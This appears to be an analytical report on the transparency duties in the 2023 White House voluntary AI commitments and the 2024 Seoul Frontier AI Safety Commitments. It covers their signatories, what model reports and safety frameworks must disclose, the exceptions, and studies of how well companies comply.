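# The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul transparency pledges as baselines for AI developers' disclosure

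## The two sets of commitments and who made them

The White House commitments are eight voluntary undertakings on artificial intelligence that leading companies made to the Biden administration, which announced them in July 2023. In the sixth, the reporting pledge, the companies promised to publish reports on significant new models. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In these, leading companies promised governments that they would publish a document on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Under a further heading, the transparency outcome, they promised to be open about how they put that document into practice.

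Both sets can serve as a baseline, the least a developer must publish to keep its word. How much such a baseline achieves depends on what companies were doing before they signed. If a developer already published everything a pledge required, its later reports show that it kept the promise but not that the promise changed anything. The question for both sets is therefore whether the pledges determined what developers disclosed or only recorded what they were already disclosing.

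### Promises without a penalty or a monitor

A voluntary commitment to a government is a public promise that a company makes at the government's invitation, with no legal obligation to make or keep it. In the White House's July 2023 text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies "intend" their commitments to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. The text presents the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. When more companies joined in September 2023, the White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

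Neither set of commitments carries a penalty for breaking it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted this about the White House commitments within days, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), but added that they could be enforced indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and it has treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as one. The agency would have to choose to bring a case, and the promise would have to be clear enough for the agency to show that the company broke it.

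Neither set created a body to check on the signatories. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call the lack of monitoring a key design flaw of the American set. Without it, a company can sign and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. They suggest that companies should have had to report what they had done about each commitment six months after signing, which the White House did not require. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI but, as Wang and colleagues note, left the companies' White House commitments in place.

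The Seoul text, published in full in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), comes somewhat closer to providing a way to check compliance. Signatories agree to show how they have met the commitments by publishing their risk document before the next summit, in France. Outsiders can see whether the document exists, but each company writes its own, and the text doesn't provide for anyone to review it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments the day they were announced and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

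The commitments have no official monitor, so outside researchers have done some of the monitoring. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories on their public record, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the risk documents that Seoul signatories have published.

### The signatories

Companies joined the White House commitments in three rounds. Seven signed on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth on 26 July 2024, according to a White House update on its executive order.

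The September signatories agreed to a slightly different document from the July one. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers a company's new model if it surpasses that company's own best model, whereas the July version required it to surpass the industry's best. The second round also brought in different kinds of firms, and Wang and colleagues observe that some signatories largely do not develop models, so parts of the text fit them poorly. If such a company publishes few model reports, that is less significant than if Google or OpenAI did.

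The Seoul list was international from the start. The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, named sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Mistral in France and Zhipu.ai in China.

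Four companies joined later, and the UK government added their names to its official page on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The French summit, the deadline for signatories to publish their risk documents, opened the following Monday.

Of the 26 companies on the two lists, ten appear on both.

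| Commitments signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both sets | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| White House only | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Seoul only | 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

The differences matter because they determine which promises each company can break. xAI, which develops the Grok models, and Mistral never signed the White House commitments, so neither would break the reporting pledge by releasing a major model without a report on its safety tests. That company might still fall short of what it agreed to in Seoul. In the opening paragraphs of the Seoul text, every signatory affirms a list of current best practices that repeats the eight White House commitments in shortened form, including public reporting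 of a model's capabilities and limitations. xAI and Mistral therefore accepted a one-line version of the reporting pledge, without the details of what a report should contain.

Apple, Adobe and four other companies signed only the White House commitments, so they promised reports on new models but not a document on severe risks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek signed neither set, so measuring its disclosures against these pledges can show how it compares with its competitors, but not that it broke a promise.

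The companies also signed at different times. Apple joined the White House commitments in July 2024, a year after OpenAI, and Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025. Anyone checking a particular release needs to know what its developer had signed by the release date.

### Model reports, safety frameworks and related terms

Developers meet these promises through two kinds of document. The first is the model report, which here means any document about a single model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Companies call theirs a "model card", "system card" or "service card". One example is OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which the company lists with several others in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

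Much of the evidence in a model report comes from red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm. OpenAI (2024) reports that more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks this way before its release.

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. It applies to a line of models, including ones not yet built. For instance, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rules out deploying any model whose risk score remains above "medium" after safeguards.

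A disclosure clause is the part of a safety framework that commits the developer to making something public. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic (2023) committed to publishing model cards for significant new models, covering their capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. Such a clause links the framework to the model report by making the report a requirement rather than a habit.

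### The first frameworks and the two pledges

Three developers published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, according to the dates on their own pages. Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, the cover of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is dated 18 December 2023, and Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented Google DeepMind's framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024.

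| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies join them |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 27 October 2023 | The UK government publishes a paper on the safety policies it has asked leading companies to set out |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
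| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple joins the White House commitments |
| 7 February 2025 | Four more companies join the Seoul commitments |
| 10 February 2025 | The Paris summit, the deadline for Seoul signatories' frameworks, opens |

These documents were first versions and have changed a good deal since. METR's *Published company policies* traces Anthropic's framework from version 1.0 to version 3.4, so a test of any release has to use the version in force at the time.

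Anthropic and OpenAI had already done the main thing they promised in the Seoul commitments, which was to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists them and Google DeepMind as the three signatories with detailed frameworks before the summit. The request in the British press release was for companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". On the day of the summit, OpenAI said the commitments were in line with steps it had taken and cited its own framework as the kind of document they called for.

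It is harder to tell whether the Seoul commitments prompted Google DeepMind's framework, which came out on a Friday, before the Seoul announcement the following Tuesday. Dragan and colleagues mention neither set of commitments, but they aim to have the framework fully in place by early 2025, when the Seoul signatories' frameworks were also due. A company about to sign such a promise has an obvious reason to publish first, but the dates fit equally well with a framework that was coming out anyway.

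The White House commitments came before all three frameworks and so could have influenced them. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework one more way of meeting the July 2023 commitments, which it had already cited in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the announcement of the team that would write the framework. Anthropic wrote that the measures it applied to its current models overlapped substantially with its White House commitments. Its passage on protecting model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, reproduces most of the wording of the third White House commitment.

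None of the eight White House commitments calls for a safety framework, and the idea had other sources. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, with originating the approach that inspired its policy. It also told the British government, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. The British government was another influence. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it asked leading companies to set out their policies in nine areas, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first. Seven months later, Dragan and colleagues used nearly the same phrase for the approach that Google DeepMind was following. The White House commitments may have shaped the frameworks' contents, including their disclosure clauses, but they do little to explain why companies wrote them.

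Model reports raise the same difficulty. In September 2023, two months after the White House pledge, Anthropic listed model cards among current best practices for deployment, which suggests that the practice predated the pledge. But OpenAI's 2025 update describes the contents of its system cards in language very close to that of the reporting pledge. A company might write that way because the pledge had guided its reports, or because it was using the terms its audience expected to describe reports it would have published anyway. Wang and colleagues found that public information is not enough to tell whether signatories changed their conduct, which is one reason they wanted companies to report on it directly.

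The other thirteen original Seoul signatories each promised a safety framework before publishing a detailed one, and had less than nine months to write it. A framework that one of them published in that period is therefore stronger evidence that a pledge changed a company's behavior than anything in the early record of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

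## What the White House reporting pledge requires

The reporting pledge, as the White House published it in July 2023, consists of a heading and three sentences. In the heading, companies promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate ..." and to discuss societal risks such as effects on fairness and bias. The reason given in the first sentence is that users should understand the known abilities and limits of the systems they use. In the second, the companies commit to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope".

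Under the third sentence, the reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted", with an exception for some findings about dangerous capabilities, and "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use". They should also discuss the model's effects on societal risks and give the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment".

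In commitment 1, on red-teaming, the companies also promise to make their "red-teaming and safety procedures" public in transparency reports. This is the term commitment 1 uses for the reports under commitment 6.

The companies "commit" to publish a report, but the pledge lists only what the report "should" include. On a strict reading, a company could keep the firm part of its promise by publishing a page of benchmark scores. That reading would give no purpose to the third sentence, which lists the contents, so a fair baseline treats the contents as required too. Capabilities and domains of use appear in the heading but not in the list, so a company can reasonably claim to have kept that part of the promise by publishing them elsewhere, such as in a usage policy.

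### The checklist

Together the two commitments yield eight items.

| Item | Plainly enough | Plainly not enough | Arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark results, or a description of what the model can do | No public description of the model's abilities | A launch announcement with a few chosen examples |
| Limitations | Specific weaknesses of this model that affect where people should use it | Remarks on the weaknesses of AI in general | A list of safety problems with little on other weaknesses |
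| Appropriate uses | A statement of the uses the developer intends | A list of prohibited uses and nothing else | Marketing pages that show what customers do with the product |
| Inappropriate uses | A list of prohibited or unsuitable uses for this model | Nothing on misuse or unsuitable uses | A usage policy for all the company's products |
| Safety evaluations | An account of each test and its outcome, including tests for dangerous capabilities | A statement that the company tested for safety, with no details | Results on offensive language and bias alone, from a company that ran no other tests |
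| Societal risks | A discussion of this model's effects, including on fairness and bias | A general statement of ethical principles | A discussion of other social harms that omits fairness and bias |
| Results of adversarial testing | What the testers managed to make the model do, or how often they succeeded | A description of the testing without its findings | A one-line verdict, or results from an earlier version of the model |
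| Red-teaming and safety procedures | Who tested the model, for which risks and how, and what other safety steps the company took | A statement that red-teaming took place | A full account of red-teaming with nothing on other safety steps |

Wang and colleagues wrote a pass-or-fail test for each of the first seven items and applied the tests to each signatory's flagship model at the end of 2024. Their reasons for giving or refusing credit show where the pledge's wording is open to dispute.

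The assessment was lenient on capabilities. A press release was enough for Adobe's image generator, and Inflection passed with sample prompts and responses. The assessment was stricter on limitations, requiring weaknesses specific to the model. Apple failed because the limitation in its technical report concerned the general use of language models as graders. Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supports. The system card for OpenAI's o1 model describes a number of safety problems, but OpenAI failed because the card lacked a comprehensive account of the model's limitations. OpenAI could fairly dispute that decision, since the pledge asks only for "significant" limitations that bear on appropriate use.

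OpenAI's usage policies list what customers may not do. Wang and colleagues counted them as a report of inappropriate uses but not of appropriate ones, which seems reasonable. It is less clear whether a company-wide policy should count at all. The pledge covers a "model or system", which gives a company some latitude, but a general ban on illegal uses doesn't help a user judge where a particular model is unreliable. Amazon came closer to doing that when it said its Nova models were not designed to give legal, medical or financial advice.

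Safety evaluations are the most disputable item. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for tests of severe risks, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or harm to children. Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere published safety results but failed because none covered severe risks. Yet the pledge asks for the evaluations "conducted". If a company ran no tests for weapons risks, a report without them may be complete, and the company's failing is under commitment 1, which promises red-teaming with significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, the use of tools, self-replication, and bias and discrimination. If the company ran such tests and left them out, only the exception for dangerous capabilities could excuse the omission. An outsider often can't tell from the report whether the company ran the tests.

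The red-teaming topics a company pledged to cover also depend on when it signed. In September 2023 the White House limited the list to topics relevant to "the model's capabilities and use case". Nvidia and Cohere signed that version, so they can argue that weapons tests were irrelevant to their models. Microsoft can't rely on that wording because it signed in July.

On societal risks, Wang and colleagues gave no credit to Meta, whose model card for Llama 3.3 covered weapons, cybersecurity and child safety but not fairness or bias. They gave OpenAI credit for assessing weapons risks and effects on different occupations. A report that ignores fairness and bias is a weak fit for the pledge, which mentions both in its heading and again in its list of what reports should include. But the pledge names them only as examples, so either company could defend its choice of topics.

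The pledge requires companies to report the results of adversarial testing. Amazon's report on Nova described red-teaming by people and by software, inside and outside the company, but did not give the findings. Google's report on Gemini and Meta's on Llama also omitted their findings, and all three companies failed the item. Their descriptions would still count towards the eighth item, the disclosure of procedures, which Wang and colleagues do not test separately.

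### Which releases need a report

The pledge requires a company to report on each release that is new, significant, public and within scope. Because the release must be public, the pledge does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, however powerful. A developer could use its strongest model to write code or do research for months without reporting on it until its release. The pledge does not define a public release, so it is unclear whether a release to a small group of chosen customers counts.

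The pledge also doesn't define "new" or "significant". It is unclear whether an upgrade sold under an old name counts as a new model, and the company first decides which of its releases are significant. In commitment 1, companies promise red-teaming under nearly the same condition, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". A company that says it red-teamed a model to meet commitment 1 would struggle to argue that the release was too minor for a report.

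The July pledge covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so it did not require the companies to report on those models.

The word "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the day a new model is released. On the first reading, the pledge covers any new model more powerful than a fixed set of older ones, so it covers more releases as the industry improves. On the second, the model has to be more powerful than everything competitors have released by then, so the pledge doesn't cover one that comes a close second. The text also doesn't say how to measure overall power, so a developer whose model led on programming but trailed on other tasks could argue that it wasn't beyond the frontier.

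In September the White House changed the point of comparison from the industry's frontier to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". A developer that never catches up with the leaders might never have to report under the July wording, but under the September wording it must report each time it releases a model better than its own best. For the company with the industry's best model, the two versions usually cover the same releases. Neither version covers a smaller or cheaper model that is less capable than the company's existing best.

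The September scope also has a gap, because it refers to the best model a company has "produced" rather than released. Suppose a developer keeps its strongest model for internal use and releases a weaker one. If "current" means the day of release, the weaker model is outside the scope, even if it is the best the developer has ever released. The July text avoids this problem by giving released models as its example of the frontier.

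The September document doesn't state whether its scope also applies to the seven July signatories. Wang and colleagues describe it as a change to the commitments in general. They examined each company's flagship model regardless of which version the company had signed, so they didn't have to settle the question to score the companies.

### The exception for dangerous capabilities

Companies should report safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The exception makes sense because a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help someone make one.

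The wording lets a company withhold only what would be irresponsible to disclose, so a wish to hide a poor result or protect a trade secret doesn't qualify. "To the extent" also suggests that disclosure can be partial. A developer could withhold the prompts and technical answers but still report that it ran the test and what it concluded about the risk. But each company decides for itself what is responsible, and it doesn't have to say when it has left something out.

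The pledge attaches the exception to safety evaluations but not to the results of adversarial testing, which it lists later in the same sentence. Red-team findings on whether a model helps with weapons belong to both categories, and a company would reasonably apply the same caution to both. It would have a harder time using the exception to withhold red-team findings on a subject such as discrimination.

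The July document's preamble says that companies have a duty to assess their systems' potential biological, cybersecurity and societal risks, which includes "making the results of those assessments public", and it makes no exception. The preamble sets out the administration's principles, and the companies' undertakings follow in a separate list, so the specific exception probably prevails over this general statement. But because the preamble names biological and cybersecurity risks, a July signatory would find it difficult to defend publishing nothing about its tests for them. The September document has no preamble, so the companies that signed it accepted the exception without a general statement in favor of publication.

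### What the text leaves open

The pledge sets no deadline, so a company could publish its report on the day of release, a month later or a year later without contradicting the text. The best argument for prompt publication comes from the pledge's stated purpose, because users can't understand the limits of a system they are already using if the report hasn't come out. This favours publication by the day of release, but a late report still wouldn't be a clear breach.

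The pledge also doesn't require a particular format. A developer may put everything in one system card or spread it over a technical report, a web page and a usage policy, and it has no duty to update any of these when the model changes. The pledge doesn't set a level of detail either, so either a sentence or a chapter on bias would count as a discussion of societal risks.

These gaps make the commitments harder to apply consistently. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team independently made 480 yes-or-no decisions covering all eight commitments and agreed on 363 of them, or about 76 percent. The researchers name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, which they settled by discussion.

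The pledge also does not specify how test results should affect a release. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that companies are not required to brief senior decision-makers on red-team findings before launching a model. Outside experts might also test an early version that the company later changes. A report could therefore give accurate results for a model that differs from the one on sale, or describe serious problems in a model that the company released anyway.

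No official body monitors the pledge, but the public can see whether a company has published a report, and a company whose report nobody can find has not met the commitment. Most of the other commitments are harder to check. For example, a company may be sharing information privately with a government, as it promised, without leaving any public evidence. A monitor would matter much more for checking a report's accuracy, since readers have only the developer's word that it ran the tests it describes and reported all the important results.

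The commitments also have no end date. They remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text doesn't specify whose regulations. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* read the clause as referring to US federal regulators and called it an open question when they would act. A state law or the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation in July 2023, might also satisfy the clause.

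It is also unclear whether one commitment can lapse without the others. For example, a law that required model reports but not watermarks would cover the issues in commitment 6 but not those in commitment 5. The phrase "come into force" does make clear that the promise still applies after a law passes, until that law takes effect.

### The negotiation and reception in 2023

The companies helped to write the pledge. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, an autumn 2023 profile of White House deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, the White House met the chief executives of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic in May and told them to return in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out possible commitments. When critics called the result toothless, officials replied that it was what they could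 get in a month. This process helps to explain the pledge's open-ended wording, since seven competitors had to agree to the same text.

The administration also consulted 20 other countries. Common Dreams (2023), a progressive news site, published the list and quoted a privacy specialist who pointed out that the European Union wasn't on it.

Observers disagreed at the time about whether the pledges would change anything. A New York Times report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, cited experts who thought the companies' practices already reflected the commitments. It described the rules as largely "the lowest common denominator" and open to a different interpretation by every company.

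A White House official gave reporters a different account, saying that the commitments would change the status quo in some cases, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023) reports that an official acknowledged that some companies, including OpenAI, already used red teams. The aim was to make red-teaming general practice and to push the companies further on safety, security and transparency. These accounts are compatible if the pledge recorded what the leading companies already did and asked the others to match it.

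Some news coverage made the reporting pledge sound broader than it was. The New York Times summary said the companies would report on their systems "on a regular basis", but the pledge's text ties each report to a release and requires none between releases.

Much of the criticism concerned enforcement. EPIC, a privacy organisation, noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the administration had announced no way to hold the companies to account. O'Brien and Miller's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) quoted James Steyer, head of the non-profit Common Sense Media and Reed's former employer, who doubted that technology companies would live up to a voluntary pledge. The White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised in an NPR interview on Michigan Public (2023) to "use every lever that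 we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but said that legislation was necessary.

Several supporters defended the pledges as a beginning. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called them a "modest, but necessary, step", and Rob Reich of Stanford University welcomed the companies' agreement on basic norms, Common Dreams reported. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said transparency about risks was essential to AI safety, but she also wanted enforceable requirements.

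Supporters and critics agreed more on the need for a law than on whether the pledges would help bring one about. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) observed that the pledges fell well short of bills then before Congress and could serve as an excuse to delay tougher legislation. Ee and O'Brien thought it too early to know whether the commitments would help or hinder regulation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House adviser, found the content "a bit of a mixed bag" but argued that if companies could accept guardrails voluntarily, it would be harder to claim that guardrails would end innovation.

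## What the Seoul transparency outcome adds

The reporting pledge concerns individual models, while the Seoul commitments mainly concern how a company decides that a model is too dangerous, what it does then, and how much of this it lets outsiders see. In the UK government's published text, two of the four disclosure duties appear in the preamble. The other two make up Outcome 3, which aims for approaches to safety that are "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments".

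| Duty | Place in the text | Deadline | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks | Preamble | The next summit, in France | None |
| Provide public transparency on carrying out paragraphs I to VI | Paragraph VII | None | Added risk, or sensitive commercial information |
| Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the model's risks, the framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it | Paragraph VIII | None | None |
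| Publish updates when the approach changes, with reasons | Preamble | None | None |

The commitment to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check because it has a due date, which not every signatory met. The preamble gives the framework's subject but not its contents. Paragraph VIII refers to the framework "as described under I-VI", so those paragraphs set its minimum contents.

A framework needs thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate safeguards. The company should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It must also describe how it will select safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. A footnote adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to assess this.

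### Reporting on what the company did

Signatories promise in paragraph VII to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)". Those paragraphs commit companies to assessing each frontier model's risks, setting thresholds, checking how close the model is to a threshold, choosing safeguards, continuing to improve their methods, and assigning staff and resources to the work.

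A framework mostly describes planned assessments and safeguards, often before the model in question exists. Implementation covers whether the company then ran the assessments, what it concluded and which safeguards it applied. A company that publishes only a framework has disclosed its plan but not whether it followed it.

The industry has read the duty as less demanding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sets out a preliminary consensus among the group's member developers, assigns paragraphs VI to VIII to the governance part of a framework, where a firm would outline its process for transparency. The brief suggests only that firms "consider committing" to publish information about their risk assessments. If that were enough, a company could satisfy paragraph VII by stating what it intends to disclose. That is hard to reconcile with the word "implementation", since a promise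 to disclose later gives no information about what the company has done.

However, Paragraph VII doesn't require a separate account of each model. A company could report on all its models once a year or put the information in its model reports. Someone checking a single release might find the account late or very general but couldn't call that a breach.

Outsiders also have to read what companies publish. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, people paid almost no attention to the contents of the existing frameworks or to whether companies were following them. Reports on implementation would let outsiders check compliance, but the commitments don't make anyone responsible for doing so.

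Paragraph VII also reaches further back than the White House pledge, which applies only once a company releases a model. Under paragraph I, signatories assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", so their public account could begin before training does. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what it might include:

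- the expected dates of training and the amount of computing power
- a description of the training data
- the model's expected capabilities, and whether they will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will monitor the model during training
- the location, ownership and energy source of the computers
- the security measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Some of these items would help outsiders check others. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's capabilities and the computing power and data used to train it. If a company's forecast of capabilities didn't fit its figures for computing power, data and training time, outsiders could ask why. If the company named its testers in advance, outsiders could later check whether those testers had received the promised time and support.

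Belfield presents the list as things companies could share, and the qualifier "as appropriate" allows them to share less, so a developer that announces none of this before training hasn't clearly broken its pledge.

### The exception in paragraph VII

Under the Seoul pledge, companies owe public transparency "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to ...". This exception applies to everything a company might say about paragraphs I to VI, and it lets companies withhold information for commercial reasons. The White House exception, for safety findings that would be irresponsible to disclose, is much narrower.

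The wording leaves it unclear whether a company must weigh both increased risk and the disclosure of commercial information against the benefit to society, or only the latter. If only the latter, any increase in risk would justify withholding information. Companies would then have to disclose little, because almost any detail about a dangerous capability might slightly help someone misuse it. The better reading is that a company must weigh both.

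Belfield describes the commercial part as a proportionality test that weighs how sensitive the information is against how much society would gain from having it. Where publishing the full information could increase risk, he proposes publishing a limited version and giving the rest to trusted actors such as governments. For example, a company might state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and privately tell its government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached.

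The names of outside testers are another easy case. Companies already publish them in system cards after training, so they can hardly be commercially sensitive, and Belfield thinks naming them would add little or no security risk.

It is harder to decide whether companies should disclose training dates and computing power. Disclosure could reveal a company's costs and release plans to its competitors, but if the public knew the dates, schools, universities and job centres could prepare for a more capable model. Belfield says these considerations must be weighed against each other but does not say which should prevail. He also reaches no firm answer on training data or expected capabilities, so two companies could apply the test in good faith and publish quite different information.

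The company itself weighs the commercial cost of disclosure against the benefit to society. The Seoul text doesn't name anyone to review its decision or require it to disclose that it has withheld something. Because the company bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to other people, it has a reason to overestimate the cost. Seven months before the Seoul summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had suggested a remedy that the Seoul text doesn't include. A panel of independent experts could oversee companies' policies on what to share, to make sure that decisions to withhold were justifiable.

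Because the exception is worded "insofar as", a company may withhold only the information whose disclosure would do disproportionate harm, and it should publish a summary if the summary is harmless. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* overstated the exception when it reported that companies would not have to provide "any information" where it applied.

Under the Seoul outcome, a company that can't publish some details "should still share" them with trusted actors, including its home government or a body appointed for the purpose, "as appropriate". The White House reporting pledge has no equivalent provision, although the companies separately promised to work towards sharing information on risks with governments.

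A footnote defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, which is China for Zhipu.ai and France for Mistral. Neither company has a specific duty to give the withheld details to the British or South Korean governments, which announced the commitments. The public can't see whether a company has shared those details with anyone.

### What "if at all" means

In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of the companies' models, judging whether their safety frameworks are adequate, and checking whether the companies follow them. The text gives governments, civil society, academics and the public as examples of external actors.

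The words "if at all" allow a company to answer that no outsiders take part. A company that writes "no external party reviews our adherence to this framework" has met the duty for that activity, but one that doesn't mention the matter has not, even if it employs several outside auditors. A full answer has to cover all three activities, and a paragraph on external red-teaming covers only the first.

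Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, overstates paragraph VIII by writing that external actors "should be engaged" in assessing risks, the company's plans and its follow-through, which the paragraph doesn't require. The Frontier Model Forum asks for less than the paragraph does. It advises firms to indicate how outsiders helped to develop the framework, "if applicable", so a firm that consulted nobody could leave the subject out. Helping to develop a framework is also different from judging whether it is adequate or whether the company follows it.

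Other parts of the text do call for outside involvement. Signatories should set thresholds "with input from trusted actors", and the preamble commits them to external as well as internal red-teaming. A company that said no outsider took part in assessing its models' risks would satisfy paragraph VIII but also admit to falling short on red-teaming. The duty to disclose therefore has some force, because an honest answer can reveal a failure that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

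Paragraph VIII doesn't specify to whom the company must explain. Since the public is one of the external actors it mentions, the natural reading is that the company should publish its explanation, and the Forum assumes that the explanation belongs in the framework. A company that explained itself only to its government could argue that it had complied, but the argument would be weak.

### Changes and the reasons for them

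The preamble allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". This covers changes to any of paragraphs I to VIII, so a company that decides to disclose less should announce that too. The White House pledge has no similar provision.

A company can give reasons for a new version of its safety framework without identifying what it changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this happens by comparing successive versions of frameworks with the developers' accounts of each revision. For 64 percent of the changes that altered what a commitment required, the developer's account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30 percent under a more lenient standard that accepted a mention of the general class of commitment.

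The omissions also favoured the companies. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left 70 percent of the weakenings out of their accounts, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. These figures depend on many judgments about wording, and the gap between the strict and lenient figures shows how much the definition of an announcement matters. An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no second person coded them independently.

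Zhu distinguishes a justification, which explains why a framework changed, from an enumeration, which lists what changed. The Seoul wording arguably requires both, since companies pledged transparency on the change "including" their reasons. A blog post about lessons learned would provide only part of this. But the text doesn't require a list of every change, so a company that describes and explains the main ones can reasonably claim to have complied.

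For five of the 19 revisions that Zhu classified, Anthropic published a redline, a copy marked up to show every alteration. Six others came with an itemised list of changes and four with a narrative account. xAI gave no account of the remaining four, all its own. It had signed the Seoul commitments, so it broke this promise unless those revisions left its approach unchanged. Developers also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number, a change that readers could easily miss if they don't keep old copies.

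### Model reports as a "current best practice"

The Seoul preamble's list of best practices, which briefly repeats the White House commitments, includes reporting on models. Signatories "affirm their commitment to implement" the list, but it is an open question whether this obliges them to produce model reports.

The stronger reading of the Seoul list is that every signatory owes the public some account of its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The list does stand outside the numbered paragraphs, and the safety framework is meant to show how companies have met the numbered ones. "Affirm" also suggests that the companies were confirming promises made elsewhere. But several signatories, including xAI and Mistral, had made no such promise to the White House, so for them the sentence would mean nothing unless it created one. The phrase "commitment to implement"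 also states an obligation plainly enough.

The Seoul item requires less than the White House pledge. It leaves out the promise of a report for each significant release, along with the safety evaluations, the red-teaming results and the discussion of societal risks. Fairness and bias don't appear in the Seoul text.

Paragraph VII partly fills this gap. The risk assessment in paragraph I includes safety evaluations and red-teaming for severe risks, so a company's public reporting on implementation must cover them to some extent, subject to the exception. A signatory that published a model's capabilities and limits but never reported on its risk assessment would meet the preamble's commitment but not paragraph VII's. The duty to describe capabilities and limits has no exception of its own, although a company could reasonably withhold details that could help someone cause serious harm.

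### The documents between the two pledges

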